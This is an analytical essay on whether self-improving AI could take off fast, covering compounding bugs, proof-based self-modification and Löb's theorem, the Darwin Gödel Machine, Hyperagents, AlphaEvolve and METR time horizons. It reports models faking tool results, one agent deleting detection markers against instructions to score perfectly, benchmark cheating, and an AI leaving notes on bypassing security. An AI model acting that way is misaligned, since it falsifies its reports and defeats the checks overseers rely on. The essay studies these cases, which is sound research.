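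Discarding a failed attempt wastes little time only if the failure appears early, as when a program crashes in its first two minutes. If a flaw shows up only at the end of a six-week training run, and half of the runs fail, a developer who can do only one run at a time will wait twelve weeks on average for each success.

Copies don't help with an error that the tests miss. As calculated earlier, a 1% risk per change leaves only a 37% chance that a hundred changes are all free of fatal errors. If tests catch nine in ten such errors, the risk per change falls to 0.1% and the chance rises to 90%, but over a thousand changes it falls back to 37%. Tests this good therefore allow ten times as many changes at the same overall risk, and keeping the risk at that level over a longer run would require better tests.

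### How much damage a small error does

Lanier made his idea of brittleness more precise in a debate. He argued in Cato Unbound's *Kicking Off the Conversation* (2006) that a system can adapt only if small changes have small effects often enough. Otherwise the results are mostly noise and don't indicate which direction is better. He thought that living things meet this condition but software as we know it doesn't.

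Eric Raymond, an advocate of open-source software, disagreed about the biology. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier*, he pointed out that a single mutation in certain fruit fly genes can have drastic effects, and argued that people overlook such failures in humans because most of those affected die in the womb. He regarded robust software as a difficult engineering problem, but not a mystery. Lanier answered that the number of failures doesn't matter as long as enough of the survivable variants resemble one another. He was right, because adaptation needs a usable signal and can tolerate many deaths.

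But Lanier's description of software doesn't fit the weights of a modern AI model. One wrong character can stop a program, whereas a small error in one weight among billions usually makes no visible difference. Developers routinely round off the weights of a finished model to save memory, and the model works almost as well if they don't round too far. Training depends on the smoothness that Lanier found missing in software, because it works by making slight adjustments to the weights, which tend to lower the model's error slightly. Wood similarly argued that the human brain has many defects and is intelligent anyway.

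This tolerance can also hide mistakes. Suppose a bug in the data software scrambles a tenth of the training examples. The weights may adapt to the damage, so the developer gets a model that works only a little worse than it should. A more brittle program would have crashed, and somebody would have fixed the bug the same day.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of Lanier's main targets, denied that complex code has to be brittle. He replied to the manifesto in *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001), published on Edge, where the manifesto had also appeared. His examples were the software that lands aircraft and the software that monitors patients in critical care, and he knew of no air crash that automated landing software had caused. Wood likewise argued that programmers reach much higher quality when lives or missions depend on it. These cases refute the claim that complex software can't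 be reliable. They are weaker evidence about a fast takeoff, because this reliability takes programmers time, and landing software doesn't redesign itself.

### Errors that pass the tests

The most famous dispute over whether anyone can trust a large program before using it concerned missile defence. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the computing for President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned shield against nuclear missiles. He based his objections, set out in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), on more than twenty years of research in software engineering, including eight on software for military aircraft. The system's first full trial would have been a nuclear attack, and Parnas argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986) that nobody would ever trust it because actual use could not verify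 that it was correct.

*Computing for SDI*, a draft reply from July 1985, objected that no law of computer science makes it impossible to verify even the most complex programs. But Parnas's worry doesn't depend on such a law, because a program's builders may have no practical way to verify it even if it is verifiable in principle.

A successor AI is much easier to try out than a missile shield, because its job is research and there is research to do every day. Running many copies at once can also reduce some of the wait for bugs to appear. A hundred thousand copies running for a little over five minutes accumulate a year of use, which is enough to expose many rare bugs. It won't expose a bug that takes calendar time to appear, such as poor judgement about which research directions will succeed next year.

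Halpern, writing in The New Atlantis, rejects Parnas's pessimism. He considers software one of the most dependable parts of an engineering project once people have some experience using it, but he adds that whenever programmers revise it, it returns to the shaky condition it was in before release. In a fast takeoff, the revisions would never stop. If a bug takes ten weeks to come to light and the AI replaces itself every week, the bug will be in about ten successors before anyone notices.

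Yampolskiy compares the buildup of such bugs to the buildup of mutations in living things. Later errors can build on earlier ones until the system breaks down or begins to misjudge its successors. For example, if test questions leak into the training data, scores go up and the developer keeps a change that did nothing. A bug in the tests can also let in other bugs. If the share of fatal errors that the tests catch drops from 90% to 80%, twice as many get through, and the chance of making a hundred changes without letting one through falls from 90% to 82%.

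Engineers often guard against hidden faults by installing several systems that do the same job. Paul Beardow, in a comment under Wood's post, noted that this works in aircraft only if the systems don't all have the same bug. Ten thousand copies of one AI have the same weights and may have the same blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that a change is safe. Approval from a different model or a person is stronger evidence.

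A silent bug doesn't have to be permanent, either. If someone eventually finds it and the developer has kept the older versions, the developer can return to the last sound one and redo the good changes, so the bug causes a delay rather than a breakdown.

### What bugs do to the speed

Most bugs are not fatal. Suppose a helpful change raises efficiency by 2%, and one change in ten contains a silent bug and lowers efficiency by 5%. The table shows the effect on growth. In the third row, tests catch nine in ten harmful changes, and the developer discards them.

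| Out of every 100 attempted changes | Growth compared with no bugs | Attempts needed to double efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 100 help | 100% | 35 |
| 90 help, 10 do harm | 64% | 55 |
| 90 help, 1 does harm, 9 discarded | 87% | 40 |
| 72 help, 28 do harm | about 0% | never |

In the second row, growth is about a third slower than it would be without bugs. To stop progress, bugs would have to make about 28% of the changes harmful, or the 10% of changes that are harmful would have to reduce efficiency by about 16% each instead of 5%. Either is possible, but a developer who measured efficiency regularly would have to overlook a lot of damage.

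A constant loss like this lowers δ, which sets the overall pace in the growth equation. It doesn't affect λ or β, so r stays the same, and a process that would have accelerated still does. With δ at 64% of its former value, each doubling takes 1.56 times as long. In the earlier example with r = 3, ten doublings take 25 months instead of 16, and the last eight take about ten months instead of six. This is still a fast takeoff, since those eight doublings would take four years at the example's starting pace. At r = 1.2, the ten doublings take 59 months instead of 38, but that case was too slow to be a fast takeoff even without the loss.

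Losses that grow with the system are much more serious. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before. If bugs waste a further 11% of the remaining research output each time efficiency doubles, they cancel this gain and the acceleration stops. If the losses grow any faster, each doubling takes longer than the last. At r = 3 the threshold is 37%, so a strong feedback loop can keep accelerating despite losses that would stop a weak one. In the equation, the growing losses add a term κ (kappa) to β, so growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β + κ.

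Growing losses can also put a ceiling on improvement. Suppose that the share of harmful changes in the table starts at 10% and rises by a tenth of its current value with each doubling of efficiency, to 11%, 12.1% and so on. It reaches 28% shortly before the eleventh doubling, and improvement stops there. By then efficiency has risen more than a thousandfold, so even if a version of the objection is right about the long run, there may be an enormous gain first.

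### Do losses grow with complexity?

Brooks is the obvious source for the view that bugs increase faster than program size, but he argued from the structure of programs and did not measure how defects increase with size. Companies can predict the defect rates of their own products from past records, but industry-wide figures are scarce, and it's hard to know whether a program ten times as large has ten times as many bugs or a hundred times as many. Even a count of bugs wouldn't be enough to determine their effect on r, which depends on how much harm a typical change does, after testing, as the system improves.

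AI can also become more efficient without the program getting larger. A change that halves the computation a model needs may take only a few lines of code, and sometimes it makes the program shorter. Brooks contrasted software with buildings and computers, which contain many repeated elements. A neural network is more like a building in this respect, because a larger one typically has more or wider layers of the same design, and much the same code can train it. However, what the weights have learned does become more complex, and nobody can inspect that directly.

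Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves called growing difficulty the "complexity brake" in a reply to Kurzweil's forecast of accelerating progress. In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that the structure of the brain is getting harder to understand as scientists learn more about it. That claim is about the difficulty of new ideas, so it belongs to β and P3 rather than to errors. It also matters less if AI developers don't need to understand the brain. AI Impacts' summary of the argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, lists building an equivalent from scratch as one possible route, and today's developers train their models without a detailed map of the brain.

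The best indirect evidence about the effect of bugs comes from the estimates of r. The people who made AI more efficient over the past decade wrote plenty of bugs, and their software grew more complicated as they worked. The estimates include only the gains that remained despite those bugs, so they already reflect the harm bugs did and how quickly that harm grew. Subtracting it again would count it twice. Bugs lower r below the estimates only if the harm they do grows faster when AI does the research than it did when people did it.

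Losses from bugs might grow as an AI improves itself, because human reviewers would see a smaller share of the changes and copies of one model would tend to miss the same errors. Yampolskiy adds that a system may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself as it becomes more complex, so one that could fully analyse itself at the start might lose that ability as it improves. But an AI that gets better at research will probably also get better at debugging, as Wood expected, and it could assign part of its growing workforce solely to that. Losses would then grow only if the difficulty of finding errors rose faster than the AI's ability to find them.

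## How a system can check its successor

How much bugs slow a self-improving AI depends largely on how well it can tell a good successor from a bad one. It can try to prove that a change is an improvement before making it, or it can make the change in a copy and test the copy. Proof offers certainty, and theorists have studied it closely, but the self-improving systems researchers have built rely on tests.

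### A machine that waits for a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the purest version of the proof approach. A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. It starts with one part that interacts with the outside world, perhaps badly, and another that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms, which are statements that its proofs can assume. These describe what each instruction does to the computer's memory, how the environment can respond, and the machine's initial code. They also define the machine's utility, which is the reward it can expect over the rest of its life, taking into account the resources that computation uses.

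The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs small programs that each try to build a proof. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so no invalid step can get in.
2. Such a program also writes a candidate rewrite, a piece of code that would change the machine.
3. The searcher looks for a proof of one particular theorem, that making this rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the machine as it is.
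4. If it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

"Leaving the machine as it is" includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the theorem also implies that waiting would be worse. If the axioms are true, a Gödel machine never makes a change it should expect to be harmful, so it fully satisfies P4.

Schmidhuber's machine may never change itself. He accepts that it must ignore any improvement it can't prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long to find. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why such proofs are out of reach for today's AI. Whether extra tools help an AI that writes code depends on how the developer trained the model, and a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the AI in another. Nobody knows how to write axioms that would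 let the machine prove a new tool will help.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Proof also runs into a problem of principle. Suppose an AI called A takes an action only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. A wants to build a smarter successor, B, that follows the same rule and uses the same T. A can't work out in advance everything B will do, since a successor that predictable would hardly be worth building. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call this the Vingean principle: A has to trust B because of B's general properties, without forecasting each decision. So A would like to reason like this:

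- B acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe.
- Whatever T proves is true.
- Therefore whatever B does is safe.

A can't establish the middle step because of Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states formally. The theorem applies to any system T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If T proves "if X is provable in T, then X is true", T also proves X itself. Suppose X is "it is safe to switch off the cooling in the data centre". To trust B's judgement on this, A needs T to prove that if X is provable in T, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, T then proves X, whether or not B ever finds a good reason for it. The same applies to every other action, so A can't approve B unless T proves that every action is safe, in which case A can't use T's proofs to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

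Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent of this kind can't even affirm that its own reasoning was sound before the modification, so the problem isn't due to B being smarter. A Gödel machine has the same problem if the benefit of a new searcher depends on trusting proofs that the searcher has yet to find. It can still make rewrites whose benefit doesn't depend on future proofs, such as a faster routine for controlling a robot.

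### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest way around this problem is for each successor to use a slightly weaker formal system than its maker. T can prove that a suitably weaker system is sound, and that system can do the same for one weaker still. The drawback is that the systems keep getting weaker, so the chain must eventually end. But at one successor a week, a chain of a hundred systems would last almost two years, which is long enough for a fast takeoff.

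Alternatively, A can check each of B's proofs instead of trusting B. If B provides a proof that an action is safe, A can verify it line by line and has then proved the same thing itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency* proposes letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying program could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, similarly argues that a program should have to attach a proof to each change it makes to itself. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so a simple checker can verify proofs written by a much smarter system. However, the checker has to stay fixed, or someone has to approve its replacement by other means.

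Researchers have also tried changing how the agent reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent uses them to reason about itself, and offers two logics that avoid this. Demski and colleagues build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to reasoning with probabilities. They prove that certain agents that maximize expected utility never strictly prefer to modify themselves. But they describe their results as sketches, and one of the theorems assumes that the agent's separate decisions already fit together well, an assumption they call bold and unjustifiable.

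Yampolskiy mentions a related problem, the procrastination paradox. An agent that can prove a change would be just as good later may put it off forever. This requires that the agent lose nothing by waiting, which isn't true of a system that gains from improving sooner.

None of this gives much reason to expect a slow takeoff. Löb's theorem rules out one kind of guarantee, a system's proof that its own reasoning is sound. Human engineers can't prove this about their own reasoning either, but they still build better machines.

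### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to a formal model of a program, and that model may be wrong about the chip that runs it. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms says that, under certain conditions, the number that determines which instruction a 64-bit processor runs next goes up by one each cycle. If a manufacturing defect or a stray particle changes that number, the proof is still valid, but the machine does something other than what was proved. Demski and colleagues leave hardware out of their analysis as long as it runs the software faithfully. A more careful model could include a rate of random chip errors, but somebody would have to measure that rate.

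The outside world is much harder to model than a chip. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that agents that rely on proofs have to assume a probability distribution over the environments they might face. If that assumption is badly wrong, an agent can prove that a harmful change is beneficial. Even a good proof applies to only one version of the code. Yampolskiy expects a self-improving system to need a new proof after every modification, although he suspects that proving a slightly changed program correct is easier than starting again.

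Proof is most useful for small components with an exact specification. An AI might prove that a faster sorting routine always gives the same answer as the old one, or that a program under test can't edit the software that scores it. Nobody can specify "good at research" exactly, so the only way to check most of what matters about a successor is to try it out.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a self-rewriting program but replaces the proof with an exam. Zhang and colleagues started with a single coding agent, which is a program that gives a language model tools and a programming task. The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its tools could do little more than run commands and view or overwrite whole files. The system then went through 80 rounds like this:

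1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at the test tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The resulting child attempts ten tasks. The system throws it away if it no longer runs or can no longer edit code.
4. Children that do well face a longer test of up to 200 tasks.
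5. Every working child joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in Python software. The best agent could edit individual passages of a file, and it made several attempts at a task before choosing the most promising one. The line of agents that led to it got worse twice, at rounds 4 and 56. When the researchers edited the agent in place, keeping only the latest working version, one bad change made the next improvement harder to reach.

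They also tried having the original agent write all the changes. Progress soon tapered off, so the improved agents must have been better at making further improvements. However, the language model, the tests and the rules for picking parents stayed the same throughout, so the system was learning to get more out of a fixed model. One run took about two weeks. Some of what the system learned was general, since with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

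### Improving the improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, human-written procedure turns test records into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced hyperagents, which can rewrite that procedure too. They applied the system to coding, predicting which papers a conference would accept, designing rewards for training a simulated robot, and grading mathematics. The table gives the main results of both systems, as percentages.

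| System | Task | Start | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot coding, 50 tasks used for selection | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot coding, full set | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot coding, full set | 8.4 | 26.7 |
| Hyperagents | Predicting paper acceptance | 0.0 | 71.0 |
| Hyperagents | Robot reward design | 6.0 | 37.2 |

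The improvement was smaller than the jump from 0 to 71 suggests. The first agent scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the right format.

The agents also changed their own methods, adding a program that tracked scores across generations and a memory for conclusions. In one run, the accuracy of the paper predictions fell from 61% to 52%, and the system recorded that an earlier change had made it accept 94% of the papers. It then rewrote the instructions to correct this. This is a small example of self-improving software learning to debug itself, as Lanier's critics hoped it would, though it depended on a test that revealed the mistake.

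These methods also carried over to new work. After 50 rounds on mathematics grading, agents using an improver from earlier runs reached 63%, while those using the original improver mostly stayed at zero. But when the researchers ran the full system for 200 rounds, agents with the head start reached 64% and those without it 61%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The head start sped up early progress without clearly raising the final score. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement. The model, tasks and scoring were fixed, as were the rules for choosing parents in the main experiments.

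Other systems that build on the Darwin Gödel Machine change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform overall. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience with one another.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applies the same cycle of variation and selection to algorithms. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores new versions. Google's Gemini models propose edits, the function scores the results, and a database stores promising programs for the models to build on. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that AlphaEvolve's targets include the training of the models it runs on.

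Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made an important arithmetic kernel 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The kernel therefore took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. The feedback loop is real but very weak. The kernel was also unusually easy to check, because a computer can compare its answers with the correct ones and time how long it takes. People still chose the target and wrote the scoring function.

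### Choosing winners by noisy scores

All these systems favour the variants with the best scores, and a score is partly luck. If an agent solves 30% of all tasks of some type, more than a quarter of the time it will score below 24% or above 36% on a random sample of 50 tasks. The top scorer among many variants is therefore likely to be both good and lucky.

Suppose a developer tests 100 variants whose true quality follows a bell curve, and the test adds random noise. On average, the best score will be well above the mean, but only part of that lead reflects better quality. That part shrinks as the noise grows relative to the spread in true quality.

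| Noise compared with true differences | Illusory share of the winner's lead | Real gain compared with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Half as large | 20% | 89% |
| Equally large | 50% | 71% |
| Three times as large | 90% | 32% |

If the noise in test scores is as large as the true differences between candidates, half of the winner's apparent gain is not real. The winner is still much better than average, and the developer loses only 29% of the progress that a perfect test would have allowed. Like the constant losses from bugs, this slows improvement without reversing it. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the noise. But if good ideas bring smaller gains as the field advances, the true differences shrink, and tests need more tasks to stay equally useful.

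The Polyglot scores in the table above may be an example. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent gained 24 points on the 50 tasks used for selection but 16.5 on the full benchmark, nearly a third less. Some of the difference was probably luck, and some may have come from changes that suited those 50 tasks. Retesting the winner on fresh tasks, as the researchers did here, shows how much of the gain is real.

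### When the test is wrong

Selection works much less well when the test has a loophole, because a variant that exploits it scores higher than variants that do the task properly. Zhang and colleagues reported a clear case from running the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 rounds to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from faking tool use. The model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result saying that every test had passed, without running the tool. To detect this, the researchers had the program add special markers whenever a tool really ran, then checked whether the model had copied those markers into its own text.

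The best honest agent scored 1.67 out of 2. Another agent got a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it hadn't solved the problem. It had deleted the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector found nothing. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they say this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

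The risk of selecting a variant that cheats on the test grows with the number of variants searched. Suppose one variant in a hundred contains a trick that beats every honest score. The chance of selecting a variant with the trick is about 10% in a search through ten variants, 63% with a hundred, and 99% with five hundred. Scores can therefore rise quickly while the system makes no real progress, and the cheating variant may become the parent of the next generation. If the test were sound, searching more variants would help.

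Some widely used tests have serious faults. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that the Darwin Gödel Machine had used. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 tasks make up about a sixth of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Selecting agents with such a test can penalise one that solves a task correctly in its own way and reward one that has memorised the expected answer. In another 2026 audit, OpenAI found many broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type.

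Cheating can also make it hard to measure how capable a finished model is. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. That 24-fold difference is far larger than the improvement a developer would expect from a single new version.

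Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, considers verification the main gap. He argued in an interview for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) that a system might halt after the first loop if it can't tell whether its own work is good. Yampolskiy adds that nobody knows how to test for intelligence above one's own level, and that most changes make a system better at some things and worse at others. If one version is better at chess and the other at poker, it isn't obvious which is the improvement.

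These problems are less severe where results are easier to check than to produce. A developer can measure whether a successor's training method is faster without understanding how the successor found it. AlphaEvolve depends on this kind of check. Developers can't check the choice of a research direction as quickly.

### Would an AI hesitate to build its successor?

An AI with goals of its own would also have to check what its successor will try to achieve. Tests of skill don't measure this, and Zhang and colleagues warn that selecting for benchmark scores alone could make unwanted behaviour worse with each generation. Concern about successors' goals motivated much of the work on Löb's theorem. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions, so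 that an intelligence explosion would serve human interests.

Some people conclude that a sufficiently careful AI would slow down on its own. If it builds a more powerful system with different goals, it may lose everything it values, so it has the same reason for caution as its human developers. Suppose it values a successor that shares its goals at 10 and one that doesn't at 0. If it is 60% sure that the goals match, building the successor now has an expected value of 6. If another year of checking would raise its confidence to 90%, waiting has an expected value of 9, minus whatever value is lost by delaying.

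However, if a rival has more than a one-in-three chance of getting ahead during that year and leaving the AI with nothing, waiting is worth less than 6, and the AI should build the successor immediately. The same calculation applies to a developer in a race.

The AI might also be indifferent to its successor's goals. A system whose only goal is to finish its current task has no reason to care what goals the next version has, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that an AI will care. Schlak relays a Reuters report that an AI at OpenAI had left notes on how future versions could get around internal security measures. If the report is accurate, that system doesn't seem to have been wary of its successors, but one such case is weak evidence of how a more capable AI would behave.

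A cautious AI could still accept many improvements without much risk. A faster kernel or a better way of sharing work between chips doesn't change the model's weights, so it is unlikely to change the model's goals. Caution would mainly delay the training of new models. That delay would still matter a great deal, because better tools and faster code can improve a fixed model only so much.

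## How reliably AI does long software and research tasks

AI research consists largely of long jobs, such as writing the software for a new training method or working out why a training run went wrong. P1 requires AI to finish such jobs, and P4 requires that few serious errors remain in the results. The best-known evidence is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

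### How METR measures a time horizon

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 contains 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no such times, it relies on estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR records every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

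success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the success rate is one half), and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/s), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when s = 1 and about a tenth when s = 0.6.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the AI works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who already knows the project.

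GPT-5's reliability varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt could help only on the tasks with mixed results.

### The latest values

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 50% horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR (2026) calculated that the horizon doubled every 131 days for models since 2023. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that by early March the result for Opus 4.6 had already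 made this forecast look much too conservative.

The recent values are very imprecise, though. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, equal to about 16 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days. The suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours, so a model that solves most of them could have almost any horizon above that. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The later estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR treated the model's cheating.

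METR (2026) also tested how much its results depend on its own choices. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also noisy, and a typical one can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. This noise probably makes the longest tasks look longer than they are. Correcting for it might lower the leading horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A 30% reduction would set the trend back by only about two months, because the horizon doubles so quickly.

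Most of the effect of the public tasks comes from five AI research tasks that METR took from the RE-Bench benchmark. On one, training a small chat model by reinforcement learning, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. On another, about how a model's performance changes with scale, the success rate rose from 25% to 86%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. If that's true, these results are direct evidence for part of P1, although in all these tasks the AI optimises something that a program can score.

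Equal steps on METR's scale also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By this reading, the steady trend understates how much AI progress has sped up. The increase from 4 to 40 minutes took 21 months and lay mostly in the easy range, while the increase from 40 minutes to 12 hours took only 14 months. Tadepalli's estimate of the capability return has the same problem because it treats all doublings alike.

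### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

A 50% success rate is too low for much practical work, so it matters how quickly success improves on shorter tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in 2025. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, however far it has got. Its chance of success then halves with every additional h of task length:

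success rate = 2^(−t/h)

If the chance of failure per minute were constant, an AI with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete a two-hour task 25% of the time and a four-hour task about 6% of the time. The 80% horizon would always be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. The measured 80% horizons of recent models are far shorter than that.

| Model | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | 80% horizon in Ord's model |
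|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | just over 1 h | 3 h 51 min |

Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the curve METR fits to the results. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. As a test, METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. This raised the 80% horizon from about a tenth of the 50% horizon to more than a fifth.

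Gus Hamilton offered a different explanation, that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. An AI that misunderstands a task tends to fail early, so one that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. His model, a Weibull curve, adds an exponent k:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k = 1, this model is the same as Ord's, and when k is below 1, the failure rate falls over time. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord has since said Hamilton is probably right. The table compares the two models for an AI with a 16-hour horizon, using k = 0.7.

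| Length of task | Success at a constant failure rate | Success at a falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 99% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 96% | 91% |
| 5 hours | 81% | 74% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 27% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 3% |

Even with a 16-hour horizon, AI would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes in Ord's model and about two minutes in Hamilton's. For a month-long task, Hamilton's model gives a success rate about 30 times as high as Ord's, so the choice of model matters most for the long projects that make up AI research.

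There isn't yet enough data to choose between the curves. When METR tested several on held-back groups of tasks, the Weibull curve predicted the results about as well as METR's own. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Hamilton found no sign that larger models have a lower k, but his estimates are noisy and cover few models. If k doesn't improve, AI will keep getting better at long tasks by making fewer mistakes per hour, without learning from the work as people do.

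### Checks along the way

These curves describe one unbroken attempt that is checked only at the end. A research project usually has intermediate results that somebody can check, which greatly changes the chance of success.

In Ord's model, an AI with a 16-hour horizon would need about a thousand attempts to complete a 160-hour project in one go. If it divides the project into ten 16-hour parts and checks each part before starting the next, each part takes two attempts on average, for a total of 320 hours' worth of work. That is twice as much as if it never failed. The time horizon therefore doesn't limit the length of the projects AI can complete, provided that the parts are separable and failures are random. If the AI can't do some of the parts at all, as was true of a third of those two-hour tasks for GPT-5, more attempts won't help.

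The checks also have to be reliable. If half of all attempts succeed and the checks pass one failed attempt in ten, about 9% of the accepted parts contain a silent bug, and the chance that all ten parts are sound is only 39%. A higher success rate helps because the checks have less bad work to catch. At 90% per part, the same checks would let an error into about 1% of the accepted parts, and all ten would be sound 90% of the time.

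### How METR's tasks differ from real work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that such tasks are contrived. He quotes METR's own list of ways they differ from real work: they involve no other agents, rarely require using a limited resource sparingly, and rarely punish a single mistake. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

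That goes too far, since METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields. But the length of the time horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI succeeds at real tasks inside each company. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He calculates that the task lengths projected from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long as these, and that the length of real tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those projections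 implied.

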